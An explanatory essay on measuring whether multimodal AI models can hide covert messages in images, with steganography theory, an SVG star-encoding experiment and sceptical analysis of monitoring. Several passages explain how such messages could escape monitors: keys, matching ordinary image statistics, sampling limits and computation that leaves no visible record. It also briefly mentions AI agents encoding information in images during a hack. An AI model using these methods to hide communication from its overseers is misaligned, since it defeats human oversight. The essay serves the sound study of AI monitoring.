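# Measuring whether multimodal models can deliberately hide signals in images

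## What counts as a covert signal in an image

Steganography hides a message inside something that looks innocent, such as a picture, so that only the intended reader knows there is a message. Encryption, by contrast, scrambles a message's content without concealing that the message exists. Scientific American's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* recounts how ten Russian spies, whom the FBI arrested in 2010, used steganography. They altered digits in the pixels of pictures on public websites, and a recipient who knew which digits to take, and in what order, could spell out the text. Multimodal models, which work with images as well as text, can now draw pictures, read them and write programs that alter them. Whether they can also deliberately hide things in pictures, and do it well, is a newer question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as hiding.

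The usual statement of the problem comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who in 1983 imagined two prisoners in separate cells. They want to plan an escape and may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and passes on only what seems harmless. Encryption wouldn't help, because a page of cipher would alert the warden, who would put both in solitary confinement. They need to hide the plan in a letter that reads like any other.

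AI researchers have adopted the roles of sender, receiver and warden. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) applies them to language models and calls the warden an "auditor". For images, the sender is the model that makes the picture, and the receiver is the model the message is intended for, often a second copy of the sender. The monitor is the person, model or statistical test that inspects the picture for a message. The hidden message is called the payload, and its size is measured in characters or bits. A scheme is the rule that turns the payload into features of the picture. For example, in a picture of a street, the number of lit windows in each house could stand for a letter. If the receiver can recover the letters and nobody else notices them, the picture contains a covert visual signal.

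The sender and receiver may also share a key, a secret that the monitor lacks, such as which houses on the street count and in what order. *On the limits of steganography* follows cryptography in assuming that the monitor already knows the scheme, so security must come entirely from the key. This assumption is harsh but sensible, since a scheme that has worked once tends to become known. It matters particularly for models because, without a key, a monitor who runs the same model as the receiver can try everything the receiver can.

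A hidden message needs a cover with some feature that can vary without anyone minding. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons) describes prisoners who take some of the bits that prove who wrote a message and use them to carry their plan. They give up some of that proof, but the open part of the letter stays the same. Pictures have many features that can vary in this way. For example, hardly anyone cares exactly how many windows are lit.

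### Three separate demands

People say that a model "hid a message" when the receiver recovers the payload, when the picture looks ordinary at a glance, or when a monitor who is actively searching cannot tell it from an innocent picture. A grid of random coloured squares can deliver a long payload without error, but it doesn't look like an ordinary picture. A landscape with a sentence in pale grey on a white cloud looks ordinary at a glance, but the sentence becomes visible when someone turns up the contrast. A landscape with no message passes both tests of concealment, so stealth should count only when the receiver has read something.

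The recovery rate is the share of images from which the receiver reads the payload correctly. It depends on both the sender and the receiver. If the receiver reads nothing, the sender may have encoded the payload badly, or the receiver may be too weak to find a correctly encoded payload. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), a study of hidden messages in text, separates the two roles for this reason.

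Measuring undetectability requires both the detection rate, which is the share of message-carrying images that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of ordinary images that it flags. A monitor that flags every image has a perfect detection rate but is useless. The monitor can succeed without reading the payload. In *Style as Cover* (2026), a paper on hiding one picture inside another, the strongest opponent knows the original picture and the family of methods, and only has to decide whether a secret is present. Once the monitor notices a hidden message, "the sender has lost the game", in the words of the computer scientist Christian Cachin, even if the code is unbroken.

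Researchers can also ask the sender to predict whether the receiver will recover the payload and whether a monitor will notice it. A model could be good at hiding messages but poor at assessing its own success, or the reverse.

### Cachin's definition of security

In 1998 Cachin gave undetectability a mathematical form by treating the monitor's task as a hypothesis test. Let P_cover be the probabilities with which ordinary pictures occur, and P_stego the probabilities with which the sender's message-carrying pictures occur. The insecurity of the system is the relative entropy between them, summed over every possible picture x:

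D(P_cover || P_stego) = Σ P_cover(x) · log₂ [ P_cover(x) / P_stego(x) ]

If D is zero, the two distributions are identical, and no test on the images can do better than guessing, however much computing power the monitor has. A larger D means there is more difference between the distributions for a monitor to detect.

Take a model that draws lighthouses, where the only thing that varies is whether the lamp is lit. In ordinary drawings it is lit half the time. Now a sender uses "lit" for 1 and "unlit" for 0, and its payload happens to contain three 1s for every 0. Then

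D = 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.25) ≈ −0.292 + 0.5 ≈ 0.208 bits.

A monitor that flags every picture with a lit lamp has a detection rate of 75 per cent and a false-positive rate of 50 per cent, which is poor. But relative entropy adds up over independent pictures, so a monitor can do better by judging them in batches. In a batch of 100, about 50 ordinary drawings will have a lit lamp, compared with about 75 of the sender's. A monitor that flags any batch with 63 or more lit lamps will have false-positive and false-negative rates below 1 per cent.

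The sender can fix this by first encrypting the payload with a shared key. The encrypted 1s and 0s are evenly mixed, so the lamp is lit half the time, as in ordinary drawings, and D falls to zero. Each drawing still carries one bit. If ordinary drawings instead had the lamp lit nine times in ten, the evenly mixed payload would be conspicuous, with D at about 0.53 bits, more than twice the figure for the careless sender above. The sender therefore has to match how often the lamp is lit in ordinary drawings, whatever that rate is.

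So the definition is only usable by someone who knows P_cover, which is the main practical difficulty. Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data in digital media, told Scientific American that for photographs and similar media "you will never have that real model". Output from a generative model is easier to handle because software samples it from probabilities that one can write down. Samuel Sokota, Christian Schroeder de Witt and their colleagues have used this to construct schemes with perfect security in Cachin's sense. A drawing by a multimodal model seems to fall in between. An evaluator can ask the model for a thousand innocent night scenes and treat them as a sample of P_cover, but a different request would give a different sample, and someone has to decide which request is the fair comparison.

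Anwar and colleagues face a worse version of this with the written reasoning of language models, where picking out a set of innocent examples presupposes the very detector one is trying to build. Their way round it is to look at what the message enables the receiver to do. They compare the receiver with a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the scheme, and define the steganographic gap as

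Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel,

where I is the improvement on some task that comes from seeing the message. Applied to pictures, it might work like this. A receiver answers a four-way question correctly 25 per cent of the time without the picture and 90 per cent with it, while a sentinel goes from 25 to 30. The gap is 65 − 5 = 60 percentage points. This needs no reference distribution, and it can expose even a perfectly secure scheme. The price is that the auditor has to pick the right task, and the result depends on how capable the sentinel is.

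### How a model makes a picture

Models produce images in several ways, and these differ in how much of the picture the model controls.

A model can make an image by writing SVG, a text format that describes a picture as shapes with exact positions, sizes and colours. Ordinary software then turns the text into a picture. *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?* (Kezin, 13ryanC et al., 2026) points out that the model has full control over every attribute. If a lamp post can have any of 32 heights, its height can carry five bits, enough for a letter of the alphabet. The SVG file can also contain things that never show, such as comments or shapes behind other shapes, so it matters a lot whether the receiver gets the file or only the finished picture.

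A model that writes SVG cannot see the image unless it renders the file and looks at the result. Willison (2025) quotes interpretability research in which Anthropic found a feature inside a model that responds to eyes in a face made of typed characters, in SVG code and in prose. The model evidently connects the coordinates in the code with what they depict, but predicting how a suspicious viewer will see the whole scene requires much more than this.

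A model with access to a programming tool can also edit the pixels of an existing picture. A colour pixel is usually three numbers from 0 to 255, and changing the last binary digit of one of them shifts its brightness by a single step, which is too small to see. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million such digits, so this kind of method can hold far more data than a row of lamp posts. The receiver needs a program to read the data, and the compression that websites apply to pictures tends to erase it. *SVG Steganography* (Ullrich, 2025) takes up a podcast viewer's suggestion to use the SVG format to avoid such losses.

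A model has the least control over an image when it calls a separate image generator, because it can set only the wording of the request. A request for seven boats may produce six. A model may also use more than one of these methods in a single job. For example, the credits of claudia.gallery's *Fable* (2026), a short film that Claude Fable 5.2 directed, list 13 sets drawn in SVG and 61 stills from OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6.

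Finally, the model may itself be the image generator. Even then, it may not fully control the picture, because a generator relies partly on random choices that the surrounding software normally makes. Whoever controls those choices can use them to hide a message. In *Assemblage* (Jois, Ruiz and Kaptchuk, 2026), a system for getting messages past internet censors, the sender runs a diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, under a steganographic program and posts the resulting set of pictures to a public forum. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) describes a comparable method for words. At each step, the secret text determines how far down the language model's list of likely next words to go. Norelli and Bronstein call it generative steganography when the carrier is made from scratch like this, rather than by editing an existing cover.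 In both systems, people designed the scheme and a program carries it out, so they are evidence of what a picture or a text can hold, but very little evidence of what a model would manage by itself.

### Grades of "on purpose"

The word "purpose" fits software awkwardly, so the most workable approach is to sort purpose into four grades according to what people asked the model to do.

The lowest level of covert signal is one that arises as a by-product of training. The best-known case predates today's multimodal models and involves a CycleGAN, a pair of neural networks that translate between two kinds of picture. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained one on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. Network F turned photographs into maps, and network G turned maps into photographs. Training rewarded the networks for producing output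 that passed for a real map or photograph, and for returning a picture nearly unchanged after it went through both, so that G(F(x)) ≈ x.

F and G met the second condition, restoring nearly identical photographs, even though this should be impossible because a map leaves out most of what is in a photograph. In one case, G restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof from a map in which the roof was solid grey. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's local contrast, a faint, fine-grained texture appeared in areas that had looked empty. F had stored the missing detail in this texture, and G had used it to restore the photograph. Random noise of about three brightness steps in 256 did nearly the maximum damage to the restored photograph, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the hidden detail, while smooth, large-scale noise did little damage.

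The networks therefore did well on recovery and on ordinary appearance, but would have failed against any monitor who adjusted the contrast. They had got past one kind of monitor during training, a separate network that tried to tell real maps from generated ones. Nobody had a message to send, but the training objective rewarded preserving detail that the map could not visibly show, so the networks learned to encode it invisibly. This shows that hidden signals can arise without any intention, so it is weak evidence about whether a model can hide a particular sentence on request.

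The next category is the instructed message with a supplied scheme, where people give the model both the payload and the rule for encoding it. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) includes text examples, such as a prompt to put "Okay." after a sentence to encode 0, "Hmm." for 1, "Next." for 2, and so on. Success shows that the model can carry out the scheme accurately. The task is harder if people supply only the payload and leave the model to devise the scheme, as Kezin and colleagues did when they asked Claude Fable 5.1 to draw pictures with secret messages in them. The model then has to invent a rule that a reader can work out but a casual viewer will miss.

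The last grade is the uninstructed message, where a model hides something in a picture without being asked. This grade concerns propensity, what a model tends to do unasked, while the two instructed grades test capability, what it can do when asked. Uninstructed messages can overlap with by-products. Anwar and colleagues distinguish schemes that people induce by prompting or fine-tuning from those that emerge when a model trains against an overseer, and a scheme that emerged this way would be both a by-product of training and an uninstructed message. Real cases are also hard to classify from outside. Dellinger (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*, mentions that OpenAI agents encoded information in images during the Hugging Face hack, but does not say whether anyone had instructed them to, which would determine the grade.

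### Messages and adversarial images

An adversarial image is designed to make a model misread it or behave wrongly. *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) reports on a harmless-looking picture that could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data. Such a picture resembles steganography because it contains something that people overlook. But a covert message informs a receiver that reads it as the sender intended, while an adversarial image works on a target that has no agreement with the sender.

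The CycleGAN study shows how similar a covert message and an adversarial attack can be at the pixel level. Chu and colleagues adjusted an arbitrary map in tiny steps until G produced an aerial photograph of their choosing, though the map still looked the same. This has the form of an attack on G, and it uses the same kind of faint signal that F used to pass on the dots on the roof. They also found that the necessary change shrank as training went on, so G was becoming easier to steer, and they describe it as cooperating in the attack. A test that looks only at pixels could not separate the message from the attack, because the difference depends on what the receiving model was supposed to do with the picture.

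Much of the disagreement about current models comes from emphasizing different criteria for a covert signal. One view is that models can already hide messages in images, because they have devised schemes for doing so and other models have read the messages from the finished images. A second view is that these messages are puzzles rather than covert signals. The reader knew to look for something and shared no key with the sender, so a monitor with the same hint would have found the message too. A third view is that single successes and failures settle little, and that researchers should measure capacity, the number of bits an image can carry under stated limits on errors and detection.

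## The case that models can already do it

The view that models can already hide messages in images rests mainly on one experiment, which Kezin and colleagues published in October 2026. They asked Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum reasoning effort, to hide each of 50 short messages in an SVG picture. According to Dellinger, the prompt asked for "an ordinary-looking image with a secret message" and did not specify how to hide it. A new session of Fable then received a screenshot of each picture, without the SVG code, and had to say whether it contained a message and, if so, what the message was. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the same 50 pictures. Fable recovered 39 messages and Astra recovered 44.

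The researchers helped the readers by telling them to look for a hidden message and letting them write Python programs, which can enlarge part of a picture or measure the exact position of a shape. Sceptics emphasise this help, but the readers still had to work out without help which features of the picture mattered and what they stood for.

Fable's case is new because the model received a particular message and chose the scheme for hiding it. People had designed the scheme for the diffusion-model system, and the CycleGAN networks had no message to send. Fable did not invent a new kind of code, and Dellinger points out that people have hidden data in digital images for decades.

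### The schemes that Fable chose

Kezin and colleagues were surprised to find only five families of schemes, given that Fable had full control over every shape and might have produced dozens. In all five, one visual element stands for one letter of the message.

Height was by far the most common carrier. In 33 of the 50 pictures, Fable drew a row of similar shapes and gave each one a height that stood for a letter, with taller shapes for later letters. To spell CAB in this way, a model would draw three buildings, with the tallest first for C, the shortest second for A, and one of a height in between last for B. Only the scenery changed from one picture to the next. The most common scene was a city skyline at night, used in 23 of the 50 pictures. The buildings are read from left to right, like ordinary text. The reader has to work out that the moon, the stars and the other objects carry no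 information.

Other pictures used the tilt of objects to encode letters. If the 26 letters were spaced evenly over 180 degrees, neighbouring letters would differ by about seven degrees. A program can easily measure that difference, and most viewers would take it for casual drawing.

Another family stored letters in fill colours, the colours inside the shapes, using UTF-8, the standard that computers use to represent text as numbers. In UTF-8, a capital T is 84, H is 72 and E is 69. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a colour can hold a character's number directly. Kezin and colleagues show one example picture from each of the five families, and a new session of Fable could read all of them except the one with UTF-8 fill colours.

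One picture can't show that colour schemes fail in general, but this one might be harder to decode than a row of buildings. The buildings already look like a bar chart, so a reader who suspects a message has an obvious thing to measure. Colours have no such natural order, so the reader has to think of extracting their numerical values and treating them as character codes. It also has to read the colours exactly, because an error of one in a value turns T into U.

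Astra also did the drawing task but favoured different schemes, including Morse code and acrostics. Morse code needs only short and long marks, with gaps between the letters. An acrostic needs visible words, such as the names on a row of shop signs, whose first letters spell the message. So not every model given this task shares Fable's preference for height. This makes Astra's reading score more interesting, since it read most of Fable's pictures even though it tends to hide messages differently.

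### Forty stars over a lake

The best-known picture from the experiment shows a night sky over a lake surrounded by mountains. It contains the sentence THE MONSTER ACTS ON THE MOONSHINE MODULE, a statement from pure mathematics. The "monster" is an enormous group of symmetries, and the moonshine module is an algebraic structure on which it acts. The sentence is a good choice for a test because nobody could guess it from the scenery.

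With its spaces, the sentence has 40 characters, and the sky has 40 stars. The reader takes them from left to right. Only the vertical position of a star matters, and Dellinger reproduces the rule as Bryan Chan, one of the researchers, described it. A star at position 30 is a space, 35 is A, 40 is B, and so on, with five steps for each letter. If k is the place of a letter in the alphabet, and k = 0 for a space, the position is

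y = 30 + 5k.

T is the 20th letter, so the first star is at 30 + 5 × 20 = 130. H is the 8th, so the second star is at 70. E is the 5th, so the third is at 55. The fourth star is at 30, which stands for a space. Together, the four stars spell "THE" followed by a space. The whole alphabet fits within a range of 130 steps, from the space at 30 to Z at 160.

In the code for both the stars and the skylines, a later letter gets a larger number. A larger number makes a building taller, but it makes a star lower, because SVG measures vertical position down from the top of the picture. A reader who sees only the finished picture has to try both directions.

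Each star can take one of 27 positions, for 26 letters and a space. The most information that it can carry is therefore log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, and the most that the whole sky can carry is

40 × log₂ 27 ≈ 190 bits.

The sentence contains less information than this, because English is predictable. After "MODUL", the next letter is almost certainly E. This predictability wastes some of the space in the picture, but it also helps a reader correct errors. A reader that measures one star a single letter too low and gets MODVLE can fix the mistake without measuring the star again.

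Morse code, which Astra preferred, would need more marks than Fable's stars but less precision. The same sentence takes 80 dots and dashes, twice the number of stars, plus some way to show where each letter and word ends. The sender needs only two sizes that a reader can tell apart, instead of 27 positions. A message drawn as long and short reflections on water could still be readable after a good deal of blurring, while the stars need someone to place and measure them accurately.

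Results on hidden messages in text give a rough idea of how far models have come. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (Karpov et al., May 2025) reported an accuracy of up to 65 per cent for the private models of the time on 24-bit messages, or about five characters in Fable's 27-symbol alphabet. Open-source models trained for the purpose reached up to 60 per cent on 4 bits, less than a single letter. The comparison is loose because text differs from pictures, and because the paper also considered whether messages escaped detection, which most did, whereas Fable's 39 out of 50 counts only recovery. Still, a whole sentence is a much larger payload than five letters, and Fable had to choose the scheme too.

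### How reliable the readers were

Fable's recovery rate was 39 out of 50 (78 per cent), and Astra's was 44 out of 50 (88 per cent). Luck can't explain any noticeable part of these rates, because there are 27⁴⁰ possible strings of 40 characters, and even a clever guess at a plausible sentence would have very little chance of being right. The main uncertainty is how much the rates would change with another 50 messages.

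The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate this for a proportion. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of pictures and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, it is

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n ).

For Fable this gives about 65 to 87 per cent, and for Astra about 76 to 94 per cent. Even at the low end, roughly two in three of Fable's messages reach a new session of the same model. A sender could also put an important message in two different pictures. If failures were independent, at least one would reach Fable about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.22² ≈ 0.95). Failures caused by a badly chosen scheme would tend to repeat, though, so the second picture should use a different scheme.

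These intervals apply to the mix of schemes that Fable chooses, two-thirds of which use height. Fable failed on the example with fill colours, so it read at most 16 of the 17 pictures that did not use height, and therefore at least 23 of the 33 that did (70 per cent). There are too few pictures from the less common families to say much about how well each one works.

Both models read the same pictures, so the overlap between their intervals is a poor test of whether they are equally good. Some pictures are probably easier than others for any model, and a fair comparison should cancel out that shared difficulty. A paired comparison does this by counting only the pictures that one model read and the other missed. If the models are equally good, each of these pictures is equally likely to have been read by either one.

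The comparison needs results for each picture, but the totals alone narrow it down a lot. Astra read five more pictures than Fable. If Fable read c pictures that Astra missed, Astra must have read c + 5 that Fable missed, and c can be at most 6, because Astra missed only six pictures in all. These are the two extreme cases:

| | If c = 0 | If c = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models read it | 39 | 33 |
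| Only Astra read it | 5 | 11 |
| Only Fable read it | 0 | 6 |
| Neither read it | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven between equal readers | 6% | 33% |

In the first case, equally good readers would produce a five-to-nothing split, in either direction, about 6 per cent of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵). In the second, they would produce a split of eleven to six or wider about a third of the time. Astra's lead therefore doesn't pass the usual 5 per cent threshold in either case, though it comes close in the first. A split of six to nothing would have passed. Astra may well be the better reader, but 50 pictures are too few to show it.

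Fable seems to be better at hiding messages than its score with its own pictures suggests. Astra read 44 of the pictures, so Fable had encoded the message well enough for a reader to recover it in at least 44. Fable missed 11, and Astra can have missed at most six of those. In at least five of Fable's 11 failures, therefore, the message was in the picture and Astra found it, but Fable failed to read it.

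The remaining failures, at most six, could be due to either the sender or the readers. Fable might have drawn a building at the wrong height, for instance, or both readers might have overlooked a good scheme. Anyone with the SVG code can tell which by applying the intended rule to the numbers in the file. If this produces the right sentence, the sender encoded it correctly.

### Reading a message without a key

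Kezin and colleagues wanted to know whether a second instance of the model could read the picture "without any scheme agreed on in advance". The strongest part of the case is that one model devised a scheme by itself and another inferred it from the finished image, with no key. Loupia (2026), in *Une IA d'Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles*, also tells French readers that nobody had told Fable how to hide its sentence and that it shared no key with the model that read it.

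Astra read at least as many of the pictures as Fable did, although it comes from a different company and favours other schemes when it draws. A private habit of Fable's therefore can't be what made the pictures readable. If only Fable had been able to read them, the second session might have recognised the scheme because it would have chosen the same one, since two sessions of the same model share the same weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model behaves). The schemes must be ones that a capable reader can work out. Critics reply that a monitor could work them out too, but that is an objection about concealment, and the claim here is about communication without prior agreement.

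A reader could work out the rule for the starry lake without being told it. A program could first locate every bright dot, sort the dots from left to right, and list their vertical positions. The gaps between these positions would all be multiples of the same amount, and there would be at most 27 different levels, which strongly suggests an alphabet. The reader could then assign the levels to letters in order, once from the top down and once from the bottom up, and check whether either version is English.

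That last check matters most, and its strength can be calculated. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in the 1940s roughly how much enciphered text a codebreaker needs before only one reading makes sense. The number of characters needed is the codebreaker's uncertainty about the rule, in bits, divided by the redundancy of the language, which is the number of bits per character lost to predictability. For English with a 27-symbol alphabet, the redundancy is around 3.2 bits per character.

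Suppose the reader of a suspicious picture considers ten kinds of object, five properties of each, two directions and ten ways to number the alphabet. This makes 1,000 possible rules, or about 10 bits of uncertainty. Wrong rules produce gibberish, and English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per character, so a message of about three characters (10/3.2), or perhaps a few more in practice, would be enough to identify the right rule, and 40 characters would leave hardly any doubt.

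Fable could have made the message harder to decode by assigning the 27 levels to the symbols in a random order instead of alphabetically. There are 27! such orders, or about 93 bits of uncertainty. English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per character, so about 93/3.2 ≈ 29 characters are enough, in principle, to determine the order. A reader could therefore still have recovered the sentence about the monster, but only by solving a substitution cipher. A single word of three or four letters would have had many possible readings, with no way to choose between them.

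### Related abilities

Other tests of the same models make the reading results easier to believe. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, gave Fable 5.1 a cipher made up only of 64 numbers. The journal *Notes and Queries* had posed it as an open problem in 1899, and the cipher researcher Klaus Schmeh later put it on a list of 50 unsolved encrypted messages. People had tried frequency analysis, which looks for the most common symbols, and substitution ciphers, including the kind in which several numbers can stand for the same letter. Fable reached a solution in 44 minutes without human help, using about 176,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes).

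The cipher was harder than the pictures in that generations of people had failed to solve it, but easier because its numbers were already on the page. A reader of a picture first has to decide whether to measure the stars, the mountains or the reflections in the lake, and then turn them into numbers. Still, the result suggests that Fable can work without a familiar code, searching for an unknown rule for a long time and recognising the answer when it appears.

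Astra has shown an unusual ability to recognise an image from a list of its pixel values. In *What Did Astra See?* (November 2026), Eam and Skye describe converting an image of a playing card, 100 pixels wide and 150 high, into a list of 45,000 colour values. They left out the image's dimensions, did not mention playing cards, and told Astra to use no tools except the one it needed to open the list. Astra correctly identified the 
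image as probably the jack of spades, though it was more confident that it was a playing card than about the rank and suit. When Eam and Skye changed the width to 94 pixels, a less obvious number to try, Astra recognised the card again.

To do this, a model has to work out where each row of pixels ends, then form some impression of the whole. The test suggests that the reading ability may not depend entirely on image software. But recognising a famous design is easier than measuring 40 stars to within a few steps, so the test doesn't show that Astra could have read Fable's sky without Python. Reading an image without software would matter for monitoring, because a program that measures star positions leaves a visible record of what the model was doing, while computation inside the model does not. Eam and Skye raise this concern about Astra in general.

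### How far the result extends

Researchers asked Fable to hide the messages, so the experiment is evidence of capability, not propensity. The result also depends on the exact control that SVG provides. Suppose a 40-character sentence counts as recovered only if every character is right, and that errors are independent. If the accuracy per character is a, the recovery rate for the sentence is a⁴⁰. To reach 78 per cent, sender and receiver together have to get each character right about 99.4 per cent of the time. That accuracy is reasonable to expect from a model that types the position of every star as a number.

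The task would be much harder for a model that sends a written request to a separate image generator, or that generates the pixels itself without setting each position as a number. If one star in 20 ended up at the wrong level, only about 13 per cent of 40-character sentences would arrive without an error (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13), though readers could correct some of the others from their knowledge of English. The sender could also use coarser features, such as whether a window is lit or dark, but it would then need about five windows for each letter that Fable stored in one star.

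## The case that the results show puzzles, not covert signals

Sceptics can accept the results of the drawing experiment and still deny that Fable hid anything. In their view, Fable set a puzzle for a solver that knew there was an answer to find. The recovery rates show that this solver could find the answer, but a covert signal must also go undetected by someone checking for one.

### What the readers knew

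An anecdote from Dellinger suggests that the readers' instruction to look for a hidden message mattered a lot. A user of X tried the starry lake on Fable and Astra, and needed "pretty leading prompts" before the models identified the message. One person's attempt with one picture can't establish a rate, but the result isn't surprising, since a viewer who doesn't suspect the stars has little reason to measure them.

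Both sides can use this anecdote. If a receiver finds the message only after someone tells it to look, then two models acting on their own would need an earlier message or a standing arrangement, even if they had not agreed on a scheme. But a monitor that nobody has told to look would also miss the message, which is a weak kind of concealment.

The recovery rates also come only from pictures that contained a message, so they don't measure how conspicuous those pictures are compared with Fable's ordinary drawings.

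In the starry lake picture, the vertical positions of all 40 stars are multiples of five. If ordinary stars were equally likely to have any whole-number position, the chance of this would be (1/5)⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁸, and a monitor could confidently flag the picture. But a model that types coordinates may well use round numbers more often. If nine in ten of the stars in Fable's ordinary skies were at multiples of five, about 1.5 per cent of its 40-star skies with no message would show the same pattern (0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015). Someone would have to ask Fable for many skies with no message to find out which case is closer to the truth.

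For text, *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* includes a control of this sort. The researchers paired 1,500 texts with unrelated messages, and their extraction programs found none of those messages in the texts. The true rate of false findings is therefore probably below 0.2 per cent. A drawing experiment without message-free pictures or a monitor would measure only communication. It couldn't establish whether the pictures look innocent or suspicious.

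### No key, no secrecy

The main sceptical argument, which needs no further experiment, is that the messages in Fable's pictures stay secret only if nobody looks for them. The receiver had only the finished picture, a programming tool and a reason to suspect a message. A monitor can have all of these and can ask the same model about every picture, so it should be able to read the messages about as often as the receiver does.

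Anwar and colleagues define the receiver and the sentinel by the set of decoding methods available to each, and these sets may differ because of keys, prior knowledge or computing resources. Their sentinel doesn't know the scheme, and neither did the receiver in the drawing experiment. If the two sets are the same, both sides benefit equally from any picture, and the steganographic gap is zero.

They also define a normalised gap, the fraction of the message's usefulness to the receiver that the sentinel can't get at:

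normalised gap = 1 − I_sentinel / I_receiver.

Suppose the task is to state the hidden sentence, which nobody can do without the picture. Fable, as the receiver, gains 78 percentage points from seeing the picture. If the sentinel is another Fable session with the same instructions, the normalised gap is 1 − 78/78 = 0. If the sentinel is Astra, the gap is 1 − 88/78 ≈ −0.13, because Astra gains more from the pictures than the receiver does. But if the sentinel has not been told to look for a message and recovers only 5 per cent of them, the gap is 0.94. The same 50 pictures can count as fully open or almost fully covert, depending on whether the sentinel has been told to look.

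Another measure is the number of pictures that the receiver read and the monitor missed. With Fable as receiver and Astra as monitor, this is at most six of the 50 (12 per cent), because Astra missed only six. With the roles reversed, it is at most 11 (22 per cent). The real figures could be lower, since a monitor may notice that a picture is suspicious without reading it.

A shared key would help the sender, but perhaps less than expected. If Fable and its receiver shared a secret key matching each of the 27 levels to a letter, the monitor could no longer read a short message, but it could still detect that every star sat on one of 27 evenly spaced lines. To prevent that, Fable would also have to place its stars as it does when drawing ordinary skies.

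The sceptical argument applies only to the pictures Fable drew, not to what it could draw. The prompt Dellinger quotes mentions neither a key nor a suspicious reader. Putting the letters in alphabetical order is sensible if the sender wants a stranger to understand the message, but a sender might choose differently if it expected a stranger to be hunting for it.

### Monitors with too much to look at

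One could reply that real monitors have limited time for each picture. If a service handles a million pictures a day and a model takes five minutes to examine one closely, examining them all would keep about 3,500 copies of the model busy around the clock. The service would probably check most pictures quickly and examine only a small sample closely.

Light inspection would work much better against a long secret correspondence than against a single message. Suppose the monitor examines one picture in 100, chosen at random, and detects the message in 88 per cent of the message-carrying pictures it examines. A sender with a single message, which is enough to pass on a password, has a 99 per cent chance of getting it through. After 100 messages, the chance that the monitor has caught none of them is about 41 per cent (0.9912¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.41), and after 500 it is about 1 per cent.

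The monitor may also be a weaker model than the sender. People who distrust a powerful model have reason not to use another copy of it to check its pictures, and may prefer an older or smaller model they trust more. In that case, it is wrong to assume that the monitor is as able as the receiver. Anwar and colleagues' definition allows for this, since a difference in computing resources can produce a gap without any key.

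The reply seems right that "no key, no secrecy" is too strong if it means that such messages will always be found. But even on this reply, the secrecy comes from the monitor's limits rather than from anything Fable did. A message with perfect security in Cachin's sense would leave nothing in the picture for any monitor to find. Fable's messages stay hidden only until someone takes the five minutes needed to find them, and finding them will get easier.

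### Text messages that faced a monitor

Work on text has been more controlled, and the experiments often include a monitor. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pass on short messages inside harmless-looking text. A transmission failed if the decoder couldn't reconstruct the message, and a language model judged whether the text looked suspicious. Under ordinary conditions, the models couldn't encode even short messages without the monitor noticing. They could succeed with extra help, such as a scratchpad that the monitor didn't see and a chance to coordinate on a scheme.

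Fable and its reader did not coordinate on a scheme, so the text result supports the sceptics' claim that secrecy depends on prior agreement. Fable did have something like the other kind of help, the scratchpad, because it could reason at maximum effort before it drew anything. The models that Zolkowski and colleagues used for message passing were non-reasoning models from 2025 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence of what Fable can do in late 2026. The finding about which kinds of help matter is more likely to hold over time.

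Karpov and colleagues' 2025 study of 24-bit messages hidden in text found a similar dependence on help. Models hid information much better when the researchers told them explicitly how to do it. In *NEST*, a later paper that covers 34 models, Karpov (2026) reports that larger messages, of up to 32 bits, required prior coordination. Karpov also recalls that the earlier team tried and failed to get a small Llama model to develop its own secret code through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

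For NEST, Karpov asked models to hide a series of digits in the answer to an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast. The models received the scheme and a table matching digits to letters, which changed from trial to trial. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, hiding four digits without error in 54 per cent of trials. At 16 digits, no model did so in more than a few per cent of trials. But when every number in the series had only one digit, Opus 4.5 hid eight of them without error every time, and the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged only about 1 in 100 of its single-digit texts.

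This seems to count against the idea that a monitor will find a message if it looks for one. Karpov's instructions to the monitor even listed the relevant kind of pattern among the signs of hidden content. However, the monitor didn't have the table, which arguably worked as a key. Ten digits and ten letters allow 10! possible tables, or about 3.6 million. Unlike Fable's stars, a hidden series of digits doesn't turn into recognisable English when the monitor tries the right table.

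A monitor that knew the scheme but not the table could have done far better than Sonnet. The table always used the same ten letters, which account for roughly 55 to 60 per cent of the letters that would normally appear in the relevant positions. A correctly encoded text has one of these letters in all eight positions, but an ordinary text would only about 1 or 2 per cent of the time (0.55⁸ ≈ 0.008 and 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017). A short program could therefore have caught every correctly encoded text while flagging very few ordinary ones. Karpov found that a capable model is a poor detector when it reads a text and gives its impression. This is a much weaker result than showing that the messages were undetectable.

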